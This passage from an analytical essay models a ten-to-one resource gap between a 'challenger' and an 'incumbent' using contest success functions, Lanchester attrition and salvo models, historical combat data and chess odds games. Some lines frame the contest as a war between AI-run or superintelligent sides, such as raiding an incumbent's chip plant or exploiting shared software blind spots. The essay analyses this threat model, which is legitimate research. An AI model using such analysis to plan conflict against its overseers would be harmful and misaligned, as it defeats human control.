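A challenger with a 24% chance of winning each battle has a much lower chance of winning a war that requires it to win most of them. Suppose the war consists of nine independent battles, each fought at 10 to 1 with m = 0.5, and the side that wins at least five wins the war. The challenger's chance of winning the war is then about 4%. At m = 1, its chance is 9% in each battle and less than 0.1% for the war.

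Chance evens out over many battles, so the side with more resources is more likely to win the war than any one battle in it. Nine battles at m = 0.5 give the challenger about the same chance of winning the war as a single contest at m = 1.4. Applying an m estimated from battles to a whole war therefore overstates the weaker side's chances. Real battles also aren't independent, because the loser of one usually enters the next with fewer weapons, and the side with more factories replaces lost weapons faster.

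The side that wins most of the battles may not win the war, though. If the incumbent depends on one irreplaceable chip plant that a single successful attack would destroy, a challenger with a 24% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. If the challenger has to win all nine battles to stay alive, its chance is about 3 in a million. Repetition helps a side that can survive many failures and needs only one success, so the challenger would want a war in which it can repeat its raids and the incumbent can't.

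### Why the poorer side may fight harder

So far we have taken as given how much each side commits to fighting. In *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991), poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they rationally put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Hirshleifer's model assumes that each side divides its resources between production and fighting, that all production goes into a common pool, and that the two sides split the pool by applying the ratio form to the resources each puts into fighting.

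In the simplest version, the two sides' outputs add up to a shared pool and each side maximises its own income. In the running example with m = 1, the challenger puts all 10 of its units into fighting. It gives up almost nothing by not producing, since most of the pool comes from the incumbent. The incumbent's best reply is to commit only about 23 of its 100 units to fighting, because everything it diverts shrinks a pool that is mostly its own output. The pool is then 77 units, of which the challenger gets 30%, or 23 units, and the incumbent gets 54. The incumbent's 10 to 1 advantage in resources therefore becomes a 2.3 to 1 advantage in income.

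The effect disappears when fighting is decisive enough, as Hirshleifer also found. In this version, the ratio of incomes stays at about 10 to 1 when m is 3 and rises to about 15 to 1 in the incumbent's favor when m is 4.

The model gives one reason an incumbent might commit only about a fifth of its capacity, as the previous section supposed. But it assumes that fighting destroys nothing, that neither side can eliminate the other, and that the incumbent wants income. An incumbent that wants to eliminate the challenger has no reason to stop at 23 units, and the challenger cannot put all 10 of its units into fighting while it has people to feed. The paradox of power is therefore a reason to expect a neglected challenger to do well for a while, but it is a poor guide to what happens once the incumbent feels threatened.

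In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks how long such a rivalry can last. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them, each balancing production from its current resources against fighting for more. He concludes that anarchy is sustainable only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (low decisiveness) and every participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to remain viable.

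A stripped-down calculation shows why decisiveness matters so much. Let both sides always commit the same share of their resources, and let the ratio form set how they divide all 110 units after each round of fighting. The new resource ratio is then the old one raised to the power m:

- At m = 0.5, a ratio of 10 falls to 3.2 after one round and 1.8 after two.
- At m = 1, it stays at 10.
- At m = 2, it rises to 100 and then to 10,000.

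On these assumptions, the dividing line is m = 1. The viability condition may bind sooner. If the challenger needs 3 units to keep its people alive, it fails after one round at m = 2 because it has only 1.1 left. Real wars do not put every factory at stake in each round, so the actual change would be slower. Even so, a challenger that expects m to be above 1 cannot count on surviving through a long armed truce.

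### What data can and cannot tell us about m

Theory doesn't determine the value of m, and few researchers have tried to measure it. The main obstacle is measuring the inputs. Jia and colleagues note that nobody observes effort directly, so studies substitute troop numbers, spending or even casualties, and leave out factors such as morale and logistics that are hard to count. How a contest is going can also change how much effort each side makes. Basketball coaches rest their best players once a game is decided, and an army may pull back when it is clearly winning or clearly beaten. A study that ignores this can treat reduced effort as the cause of a defeat when it was a result.

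The forms are also hard to tell apart. In fields other than war, some comparisons have favored the logistic form and others a similar form based on the normal distribution. One survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

For war, most of the evidence comes from a collection of battles since 1600 that Dupuy's institute compiled. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe its weaknesses. Most of the battles lasted a day or less, and the historians who scored qualities such as morale already knew who had won. For the Second World War, the collection records only the ratio of combat power, so nobody can fit a difference form to those battles. Weapons have also changed several times since 1600, and m may have changed with them. Jia and Skaperdas report Hwang's conclusion that the ratio form fits seventeenth-century European battles.

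They also report a study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt that allows a rough estimate of m. Near the average force ratio of about 2.2, the attacker's chance of success rose by about 5 percentage points for each additional unit of force ratio, after allowing for leadership, morale, surprise and other factors. In the ratio form, the attacker's chance p rises with the force ratio R at a rate of m × p × (1 − p) ÷ R. If p is near one half, this implies that m is about 0.45.

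This is a rough estimate, and I expect it is too low to use here. Commanders tend to attack with a small force only when something else is in their favour, which makes force size look less important than it is. The estimate also describes single battles at ratios far below 10 to 1. By the earlier arithmetic, a battle-level m near 0.5 would behave like a value above 1 over a nine-battle war.

### Choosing a form and testing the choice

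For the ten-to-one challenger, the ratio form is the better default because both industrial bases may grow a lot during the war, and the effect of luck on software-driven forces probably grows with them. A reasonable range for m is 0.5 to 2, where the lower end suits a single battle and values of 1 or more suit a long war. The version with draws suits the question of survival. The difference form is worth running as a second estimate if the challenger has refuges that the incumbent cannot easily find and the total size of the two forces stays roughly constant.

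A bad choice of m usually gives implausible results at resource ratios other than 10 to 1. With m = 0.5 for whole wars, a side with a hundredth of its opponent's resources wins one war in eleven. With m = 3, a side with half its opponent's resources wins one in nine. If either result looks wrong against the historical record, the estimate that the same m gives at 10 to 1 is suspect too.

We can detect a bad choice of form by changing something that should matter little. With k = 0.02, the difference form gives the challenger a 14% chance of winning one large battle. If we split both forces evenly into nine separate battles and keep k the same, the gap in each is only 10 units. The challenger then has a 45% chance of winning each battle and a 38% chance of winning most of the nine. Splitting the war has nearly tripled its chances, though it has no more weapons than before. To avoid this, an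 estimate needs to use a new value of k for each size of battle or go back to the ratio form.

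## Modelling attrition when both sides keep producing

A contest success function gives a chance of winning without describing any fighting, while an attrition model tracks how fast each side destroys the other's weapons. For a challenger outweighed ten to one, the attrition model shows how much better each of its weapons must be for the effectiveness multiplier E to reach 10.

### The linear and square laws

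The best-known attrition models date from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov worked them out independently. Let A be the number of weapons the challenger has in action and B the number the incumbent has. Each challenger weapon destroys *a* enemy weapons a year, and each incumbent weapon destroys *b*. If every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon and switches to a new target after each kill, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

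dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that aA² − bB² stays constant. If this quantity is positive, the incumbent's force reaches zero first, and if it is negative, the challenger's does. Under this square law, fighting strength is proportional to quality (the kill rate) times the square of numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force with half the enemy's numbers and three times its quality, which loses because the enemy's twofold advantage in numbers counts as a factor of four against the smaller force's factor of three.

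The linear law describes hand-to-hand duels, or fire into an area where the shooter can't see individual targets. A blind shot is more likely to hit something when there are more targets in the area, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The product AB now cancels in the division, and aA − bB stays constant. Numbers count once instead of twice.

At 10 to 1, the challenger needs 10 times the incumbent's quality under the linear law and 100 times under the square law. The square law applies to aimed fire, where each challenger weapon takes fire from ten enemies and its own fire is spread across ten, and the two disadvantages multiply. Osipov, who worked from records of past battles, proposed a power of 3/2 for large battles, which would put the requirement at about 32 times.

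Quality here means the ratio a/b, so protection counts as much as firepower. Weapons that kill ten times as fast and are ten times as hard to kill would have a ratio of 100. In the contest success function, E equals a/b under the linear law and the square root of a/b under the square law. With m = 1, a tenfold advantage in kill rate alone gives E = 10 and a 50% chance of winning for the challenger under the linear law, compared with E = 3.2 and a 24% chance under the square law.

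The square law also affects what a small industrial base should build. If a weapon costs twice as much, the base can afford only half as many, so the weapon has to be more than four times as good to be worth the money. Cheap decoys may be a better use of resources. For a mixed force, MacKay shows that strength is the total number of units multiplied by the sum of their kill rates. Ten weapons hidden among ten decoys are twice as strong as ten weapons alone, as long as the enemy can't tell the weapons from the decoys.

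The square law may exaggerate the smaller side's handicap at the start of a very uneven fight. MacKay describes a small, technologically superior force that finds targets everywhere, while its opponents are too numerous to use all their weapons at once. Suppose each of the challenger's 10 units has 30 times the quality of an incumbent unit. In MacKay's model, by the time the challenger is down to 5 units, the incumbent is down to 22, and from there the challenger wins even under the square law. This result requires the incumbent's weapons to keep getting in each other's way until that point, which seems less likely with long-range missiles than with tanks.

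### Fighting separated parts of the enemy in turn

A challenger with no advantage in quality can still win under the square law if it defeats the enemy in detail, by fighting separated parts of the enemy's force one after another. Suppose the incumbent's 100 units stand in N equal groups, too far apart to help each other, and the challenger attacks each group in turn with its whole force. Each battle reduces A² by (100/N)², so N battles reduce it by 100²/N. The challenger starts with 10 units, so A² = 100, and it has survivors only if N is greater than 100. In general, the incumbent's force must be split into more than R² equal groups for the challenger to win.

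If the incumbent's force is split into exactly 100 groups, the challenger fights the first battle with 10 units against 1 and loses only 0.05 of a unit. It has 5 units left after 75 battles, and the hundredth battle wipes out both sides. Against 200 groups, it would finish with about 7 units. If the incumbent is half-mobilized, so that the ratio is 3.3 to 1, splitting its force into 12 groups is enough for the challenger to win. If each challenger unit is four times as good, the challenger needs the incumbent split into more than 25 groups instead of more than 100.

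The challenger must avoid attacking many places at once. If it sends one unit to each of ten garrisons, it loses all 10 and destroys only 10. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) shows that the best way to divide a force depends on the goal. To destroy as many enemy units as possible in one round of square-law battles, a commander should send just enough to wipe out some garrisons and nothing to the rest, with at most one partial attack. To get the best ratio of enemy losses to own losses, which a challenger needs if it has to fight again next month, the commander should generally send everything to one place.

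Defeat in detail also takes time. At one battle a week, 100 battles take nearly two years, during which an incumbent making 20 units a year adds almost 40 to its force. The incumbent can also combine its garrisons once it notices the pattern, although this leaves mines and power plants unguarded. Under the linear law, defeat in detail gives no advantage, because the exchange rate does not depend on how many units each side brings to a battle.

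### Adding the factories

To model a war between industrial bases, we add each side's output of weapons, PA for the challenger and PB for the incumbent:

dA/dt = PA − bB

dB/dt = PB − aA

The two forces stay constant only if each destroys exactly what the other builds, which happens at A = PB/a and B = PA/b. This balance is unstable. Suppose both sides make 20 units a year and each unit destroys 2 enemy units a year, so that they balance at 10 units each. If one side gets one extra unit, it destroys slightly more than the enemy builds, the enemy's shrinking force does less damage, and the gap widens. The enemy has no units left after a year and a half.

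Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, write the solution of the square law as the sum of a growing and a shrinking exponential, both with the rate √(ab). Constant production moves the balance point but leaves these rates unchanged. The growing part eventually dominates, and the challenger wins if its coefficient is positive at the start, which means that

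√a × PA + a√b × A > √b × PB + b√a × B

If the two sides start even, with √a × A equal to √b × B, the terms for the initial forces cancel, and the side with the larger product of output and the square root of unit quality wins. Doubling output raises that product as much as quadrupling quality does.

If the incumbent makes 60 units a year and the challenger makes 6, the challenger again needs 100 times the quality. If the incumbent makes only 20, the challenger needs about 11 times the quality. The square law therefore still applies when both sides keep producing, but it applies to the ratio of their output.

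Stocks matter more when fighting is fast. If both sides' weapons are equally good, the challenger wins if PA + aA > PB + aB. If a weapon destroys 2 enemy weapons a year, a stock of 10 is worth as much as an output of 20 a year. If it destroys one every five years, the same stock is worth an output of only 2 a year, and the outcome depends mainly on production.

The speed of the fighting also determines how long a losing challenger lasts. Suppose neither side starts with any weapons, the challenger makes 6 units a year and the incumbent 20, and each unit destroys 2 enemy units a year. The challenger's force reaches zero in just under four months. After that, the incumbent can destroy new weapons as fast as they leave the factory. If both kill rates are a tenth as high, the challenger lasts just over three years. A challenger can therefore survive longer by avoiding contact, but this doesn't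 change who eventually wins. To dislodge the incumbent, it has to change output, quality or the initial stocks.

Under the linear law, the side with the larger product of output and quality extends its lead by a constant amount each year instead of exponentially. At outputs of 6 and 20 with equal quality, the gap widens by 14 units a year. The challenger's force shrinks but never reaches zero, because blind fire becomes less effective as targets become scarcer. A war between well-hidden forces could therefore last much longer than one between forces that can see each other.

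The model leaves out attacks on factories, which the winner would launch next. Once PA depends on how many incumbent weapons reach the challenger's plants, a small lead grows even faster. This supports the earlier choice of a decisiveness of 1 or more for a long war. The model also holds output constant, but a base that expands during the war can reverse the prediction if it survives until its larger output arrives.

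### Missile and drone volleys

Lanchester's equations assume a steady stream of fire in which each shot does little damage. Missiles often arrive in a few large volleys, and defenders can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of such exchanges between warships in 1995. In each volley:

challenger's losses = (βB − yA) ÷ w

incumbent's losses = (αA − zB) ÷ x

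Each challenger unit fires α accurate missiles, can intercept y missiles, and is put out of action by w hits. For each incumbent unit, the corresponding numbers are β, z and x. Losses can't be negative or exceed the whole force.

Suppose two fleets of 10 ships meet, and each ship fires 4 accurate missiles, intercepts 2 and goes out of action after 2 hits. One fleet fires 40 missiles, the other intercepts 20, and the remaining 20 disable all 10 ships. If both fleets fire at once, they disable each other, but if one fires first, it wins undamaged. A first volley of only 20 missiles would do no damage, because the defenders would intercept them all. A modest improvement in attack or defence can therefore make the difference between a harmless volley and a decisive one.

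A challenger with 10 such units against 100 would need ten times the firepower, interception capacity and staying power per unit to lose the same percentage of its force in a simultaneous exchange. If it fires first, greater firepower alone can be enough to destroy the incumbent's force. The incumbent's 100 units can intercept 200 missiles and take 200 hits, so destroying them all would take a volley of 400, or 40 missiles per challenger unit against the incumbent's 4. With 20 per unit, five times the incumbent's firepower, the whole volley would be intercepted unless the challenger found a group of targets that the other units could not protect.

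Shooting first is a bigger advantage when weapons are more lethal. If two sides take turns with unlimited missiles and the same chance h of a kill per shot, the first to shoot wins with probability 1 ÷ (2 − h). That is 53% when h is 0.1 and 91% when h is 0.9. *Missile detection and destruction robot using detection algorithm* (2024) looks at a similar duel between two aircraft and concludes that shooting first matters even more than the chance of a kill per shot. That conclusion is too strong for weak weapons, since a first shooter with a 20% chance per shot wins only 29% of the time against an opponent with a 60% chance.

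A first volley that destroys all of the incumbent's weapons but none of its industry may not win the war. Suppose the incumbent continues to make 20 units a year and the challenger makes 6. If units on both sides are equally good and each destroys 2 enemy units a year, the challenger wins only if it has more than 7 units left after the volley. If the incumbent immediately raises its output to 60 a year, the challenger needs more than 27. The incumbent can also strike first, with far more missiles.

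Drones can fit either model. A side that uses them as they leave the assembly line fights something like a Lanchester battle, while a side that saves several months' output for one night is preparing a salvo. Saving drones suits a challenger that can hide its stockpile, since a volley too small to overwhelm the defences is wasted.

### How well the laws fit real battles

J. H. Engel published the first test based on daily figures in 1954, using American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945. His equation included a reinforcement term, equivalent to PA or PB above. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at the start and 19,000 more within six days, while the 21,500 Japanese defenders received no replacements.

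*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) refitted the data and compared the models by R², which equals 1 for a perfect fit. The square law scored 0.994, the linear law 0.903, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, 0.941. In the square-law fit, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American. To offset odds of 3.4 to 1, the defenders would have needed to be more than eleven times as effective.

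This test was easy to pass because Stymfal compared the models with the number of American troops still in action, which follows a fairly smooth curve. A wide range of models scored above 0.99. No daily Japanese figures exist. The daily Japanese kill rate that Stymfal calculated varied a lot and tended to fall, although Lanchester's laws assume that it is constant.

Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943, is a harder test because daily records survive for both sides. In *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) predicted daily losses best when he counted only units that were fighting. The linear law then scored 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. He also let a computer choose the exponents and the weights for tanks, guns and soldiers. That fit scored only 0.57, even though the linear law was among the options, so the search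 had missed the best answer.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) found that when Soviet numbers at Kursk rose relative to German numbers, Soviet losses also rose relative to German losses, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law predicts the opposite. Commanders tend to match their forces to the threat, so the two sides' numbers rose and fell together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each side's numbers.

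German ammunition use was a better guide to Soviet losses than German headcount. From the fourth day, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. The product of German ammunition use and Soviet troop numbers had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses, as the linear law predicts if shots are counted instead of shooters. An estimate for AI-run forces should also count the munitions a side can fire and deliver, because the number of launchers may be a poor measure of the volume of fire.

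Researchers using the same database disagree about which Lanchester law best fits the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in the winter of 1944–45. Jerome Bracken analysed 10 of its 33 days and found that the linear law fitted best. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) sought a better fit for the square law by adding a tactical factor and a date at which conditions shifted. However, extra adjustable terms usually improve a fit whether or not the theory is right.

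*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explains much of the disagreement. Many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, and none with constant kill rates fits very well, so small differences in method produce very different exponents. The Dupuy Institute, which helped build the Kursk database, says that Lanchester's equations failed the tests.

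The results in the table depend heavily on the exponents. These come from Bracken's general equation, in which a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers to the power g times its own numbers to the power h. The quality ratio needed for an even fight is then R to the power 1 + g − h.

| | g (enemy's numbers) | h (own numbers) | Quality ratio needed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 100 |
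| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Iwo Jima, best fit by Stymfal | 1.05 | 0 | 112 |
| Kursk, grid search by Dinges | 1.7 | 0.5 | 158 |
| Kursk, regression with free weights by Dinges | 0.53 | 1.59 | 0.9 |
| Many battles, fit by Hartley, reported by MacKay | 0.45 | 0.75 | 5 |

The two Kursk rows come from the same battle, yet one implies that a challenger outnumbered ten to one needs 158 times the incumbent's quality, and the other implies that being outnumbered ten to one is a slight advantage. The second result is not credible as a guide to war. No force at Kursk was outnumbered ten to one, so both figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The linear and square laws still give a useful range. At 10 to 1, the challenger needs 10 times the incumbent's quality under the linear law and 100 times under the square law. Weapons that share targeting data and can all reach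 the same enemy would probably follow the square law more closely than the armies of 1943 did.

Recent work doesn't narrow this range. Liang and colleagues reanalysed Iwo Jima and Kursk and report much better daily forecasts than the square law gives. But in its simplest form, their method assumes that a force will lose the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today, so its success isn't evidence about how enemy numbers affect losses. Slavík and Švígler's results are purely mathematical. Daily losses from the drone fighting in Ukraine would be a more relevant test, but neither paper uses them.

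### Signs that someone is misusing an attrition model

Under the square law, a side's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number. A common mistake is to multiply number by quality before squaring. MacKay criticises a way of teaching the model that does this, counting 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks as 1,600 units because each tank is worth 30 soldiers. Suppose a challenger has 10 units, each ten times as good as one of the incumbent's 100. The challenger's strength is 10 × 10² = 1,000 and the incumbent's is 100² = 10,000, but the mistaken method would count the challenger as 100 units and give it an even chance.

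Another warning sign is a model in which A and B stand for whole industrial bases. Power plants don't fire on the enemy, and a weapon on the far side of the planet contributes nothing to today's battle. The equations apply to weapons in contact with each other, as their better fit to fighting units at Kursk suggests. Industrial output belongs in PA and PB, minus what the enemy destroys before it reaches the front.

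A high R² proves little unless the model also beats a simple rule of thumb. In one study of Kursk that Pincombe and colleagues describe, splitting the battle into four phases raised the R² of all three combat laws to about 0.8, but using the average loss in each phase, with no combat law, did just as well. A kill rate fitted to one battle is equally weak support for a forecast about different weapons, especially if the forecast keeps the rate constant for years.

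Checking the losses per time step can reveal a poor choice of model. If one exchange destroys a large part of a force, the result depends on who fired first and how many missiles the defenders intercepted. Lanchester's equations leave out both, so the salvo model is the better choice.

Any attrition model that predicts a winner with certainty deserves suspicion. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) contrasts the fixed outcomes of Lanchester's equations with the unpredictability of real wars. Those equations also run until one side has nothing left, whereas a real challenger could retreat, hide or agree to a border. Reading "the challenger's force reaches zero" as "the challenger cannot survive" therefore assumes that it keeps fighting to the last weapon.

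## How much better strategy and skill can offset

At 10 to 1, a challenger needs an effectiveness multiplier of 10 for an even chance of winning. With the same weapons, it could gain some of that by choosing targets well, coordinating forces, deceiving the enemy and making fewer mistakes. Military historians have tried to measure such differences between armies, and the largest average gaps they report, between a well-led army and a badly led one, are around a factor of 3.

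### Measuring skill as what is left over

The overall multiplier is a product of several parts:

E = skill × technology × surprise × position

Position covers terrain, fortification and the benefit of defending. Both sides in the running example start with the same technology, so an estimate that uses a number from historical wars has to remove the effect of technology first.

Trevor Dupuy tried to isolate skill with a combat effectiveness value, or CEV. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, a feasibility study for the Pentagon, write his model as

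P1 ÷ P2 = (S1 × F1 × Q1) ÷ (S2 × F2 × Q2)

P is combat power. S is the strength of the force, counting troops and weapons. F covers circumstances such as terrain, weather, posture and surprise, and Q is the quality of the troops. The CEV is Q1 ÷ Q2. Analysts can't observe Q, so they estimate P1 ÷ P2 from losses, ground gained and success in the mission, then divide it by (S1 × F1) ÷ (S2 × F2) to get the CEV. If a force with half the enemy's strength, after adjusting for circumstances, fights as though it had 1.2 times the enemy's power, its CEV is 1.2 ÷ 0.5 = 2.4.

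The CEV therefore includes luck as well as skill, along with every error in the model's weights for tanks, air support or surprise. *The First Test of the TNDM Battalion-Level Validations* (Lawrence 1997) gives an example from the Makin Raid, a US Marine landing on a Japanese-held island in 1942. The model at first predicted that the defenders would win. Giving the Marines a CEV of 2.4 produced a reasonable prediction, though the predicted advance was still too slow. Because this value was chosen to fit a known result, it is weak evidence that the Marines were 2.4 times as good as the defenders.

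The German values below are averages from Hartley and colleagues. The Israeli values are Dupuy's, as quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* (2019).

| Armies | CEV | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against the United States, Second World War | 1.23 | Ten engagements, from 0.68 to 2.18 |
| Germany against Britain, Second World War | 1.54 | Nine engagements, picked for convenience |
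| Germany against the Soviet Union | 2.85 | Nine engagements, from 1.56 to 4.35 |
| Israel against Egypt, 1967 | 1.75 | Israel controlled the air |
| Israel against Egypt, 1973 | 1.98 | Israeli air superiority, though Egypt had good air defences |

Hartley and colleagues warn that their samples are too small for much confidence. The German CEV ranges from 1.9 to 3.9 across four fights at Kursk within about a week in July 1943. In their First World War sample, the German CEV against the United States is 0.49, which makes the Americans about twice as effective. They suggest this is because fresh Americans were fighting dispirited Germans in 1918.

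Of 33 social and economic factors, electricity production per head best predicted a country's combat effectiveness value (CEV). It gave the US an estimated advantage of about 1.75 over the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but steel production per head would have put the Soviets ahead. Part of the CEV may reflect industrial development, which the resource ratio already counts. The model also caps the CEV at 6, well short of 10, and Hartley and colleagues doubt that any historical case exceeds that cap.

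### The Eastern Front and France

Losses are a more direct measure than the CEV. In the Dupuy Institute's data on the Kursk campaign, the Soviets lost 4.8 men for every German in the 12 Soviet attacks at roughly equal odds. In 21 comparable German attacks, the Soviets lost 2.4 men for every German. If defending helped both armies equally, the German advantage multiplied by the benefit of defending is 4.8, and the German advantage divided by that benefit is 2.4. The German advantage is then 3.4 and the benefit of defending is 1.4. The institute's summary figure, which also draws on total losses, is around 4 to 1.

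Using such a loss ratio directly as E is a common error, because the two are equal only under Lanchester's linear law. A German advantage of 3.4 in losses implies an E between 1.8 (square law) and 3.4 (linear law), and the CEV of 2.85 is within that range. It still includes any difference in tanks, guns and aircraft.

The Kursk figures cover only part of 1943. Hartley and colleagues' sample runs from 1941 to 1944:

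- At Rovno, in the first week of the German invasion in June 1941, the German CEV was 4.3.
- Near Leningrad in January 1943, it was 1.6.
- At Nikopol in early 1944, it was between 1.9 and 2.6.

Surprise may explain much of the figure for Rovno. If it helped the Germans 1.5 times as much as the analysts assumed, their CEV there falls to 2.9. The later values would fit an army that learned from its defeats, but the high values at Kursk don't fit that pattern. *Performance on the Russian front*, a page on the hobby site WW2 Weapons, gives 2.68 for a German corps at Kursk that advanced 21 miles in a week while outnumbered about 3 to 2.

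Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, probably the best-known case of a country using strategy to beat an apparently equal opponent. The main armoured thrust came through the Ardennes, where the French command did not expect it. Historians still disagree about how much to credit German planning, French mistakes and luck.

The campaign is a poor measure of how large a disadvantage skill can offset, because the two sides were roughly equal in numbers. At a ratio near 1, an E slightly above 1 is enough to give the better army the advantage. The collapse was quick because of where the attack struck, which doesn't show that the same plan would have worked at 3 to 1. Much of the effect also came from surprise, which is hard to achieve twice against an enemy that learns.

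### Skill and technology in the Gulf War

In 1991 a US-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands, with 240 of its own killed. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) notes that this loss rate, under one in 3,000, was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's against Poland or France. The best published prewar forecast was wrong by a factor of three.

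Biddle argues that neither technology nor skill alone can explain the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-designed T-72 tanks almost always beats US units in modern M1A1s. Poor Iraqi skill isn't enough of an explanation either, because earlier armies faced similarly unskilled opponents and never had such low losses.

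He argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles made each position visible from thousands of metres away and barely slowed a modern tank round. Their forward posts gave no warning, so many crews were probably outside their vehicles when the attack came. With older weapons, an attacker could have exploited only some of these mistakes. At the battle of 73 Easting, three US cavalry troops (units of about 20 armoured vehicles each) destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

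Biddle's claim is stronger than Dupuy's formula, in which better weapons multiply a force's power by the same factor whoever the enemy is. Biddle argues that the factor itself depends on the enemy's mistakes. It may be modest against defenders who dig in and keep watch but enormous against those who don't. Without the Iraqi errors, he thinks coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts.

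The Dupuy Institute describes a continuing dispute in which one camp credits technology, the other credits training, and both cite the 1991 Gulf War as proof. Biddle's most detailed evidence is a computer reconstruction of a single battle, and he concedes that simulation is not reality. Whichever camp is right, the 113 to 1 ratio can't be used as a multiplier for skill, because the coalition also had better weapons, had bombed the Iraqis for weeks and outnumbered them in the theatre as a whole.

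If Biddle is right, a competent incumbent would avoid most of this effect by not making such mistakes. An incumbent would be much more vulnerable if every copy of its software had the same blind spot.

### Trading pieces for skill in chess

Wars rarely isolate the effect of skill, but chess nearly does, because a stronger player can start without some of its pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur with an Elo rating of about 1,100 played the chess engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. (Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a chess master has about 2,200.) When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without either bishop, Stockfish lost two games out of four. Without one rook, it lost only about one game in fifty.

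By the usual piece values, one side's full set is worth 39 points and a queen 9, so an engine without its queen starts behind 39 to 30, a ratio of 1.3. The amateur's plan was to avoid blunders and trade pieces. After an even trade of all knights and bishops, the ratio is 27 to 18, or 1.5. An incumbent could follow the same plan without any brilliant strategy. If it trades 5 of its 100 units for 5 of the challenger's 10, the ratio rises from 10 to 19.

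The experiment involved one player and few games, and nobody had trained Stockfish to play without pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, now has versions built for this purpose. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report much better results for the engine:

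| Engine plays without | Material ratio | Opponents and time limit | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 1.08 | A grandmaster, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A rook | 1.15 | Players averaging 2166, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | 1.15 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
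| Its queen, against an opponent without a knight | 1.20 | Titled players, 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | One player finished ahead, by 20 to 14 |

Thinking time greatly affects how large a handicap skill can overcome. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that humans played about 600 Elo points better in slower games at rook odds than in fast ones. At the slower speed, an international master (one rank below grandmaster) should break even with the engine at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang won none of his ten fast games at knight odds. In a war between AI systems, the incumbent, with ten times the computing, could think longer about each decision.

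The engine's success also depends on human mistakes. In the Jerusalem tournament, every human who won at rook odds played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes how Leela exploits weaknesses in human play, and a commenter there says that its training opponents imitate humans. A participant in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) adds that it plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which probably works less well against other engines. A challenger could likewise gain from a good model of the incumbent's errors, if those errors are predictable.

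Many of the online games probably overstate the engine's strength, because players who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, and many copy the engine's fast pace. The Jerusalem tournament is better evidence because it offered prize money and its organisers took steps against cheating. It also shows the difference between surviving and winning, since the engine won 58% of its games at rook odds but avoided defeat in 84%.

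In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), Hintze played Stockfish against itself at 20 search depths, with 21 choices of missing pieces. Missing pieces generally lowered the engine's rating more at shallow depths, where it plays worse, than at deep ones. This conflicts with the view of grandmaster Larry Kaufman, cited in the brains-against-brawn post, that handicaps matter more among better players. Hintze's paper has not been peer reviewed, and its ratings depend on several layers of curve fitting. It doesn't settle whether a resource lead would matter more or less between two superintelligent sides than between weaker ones.

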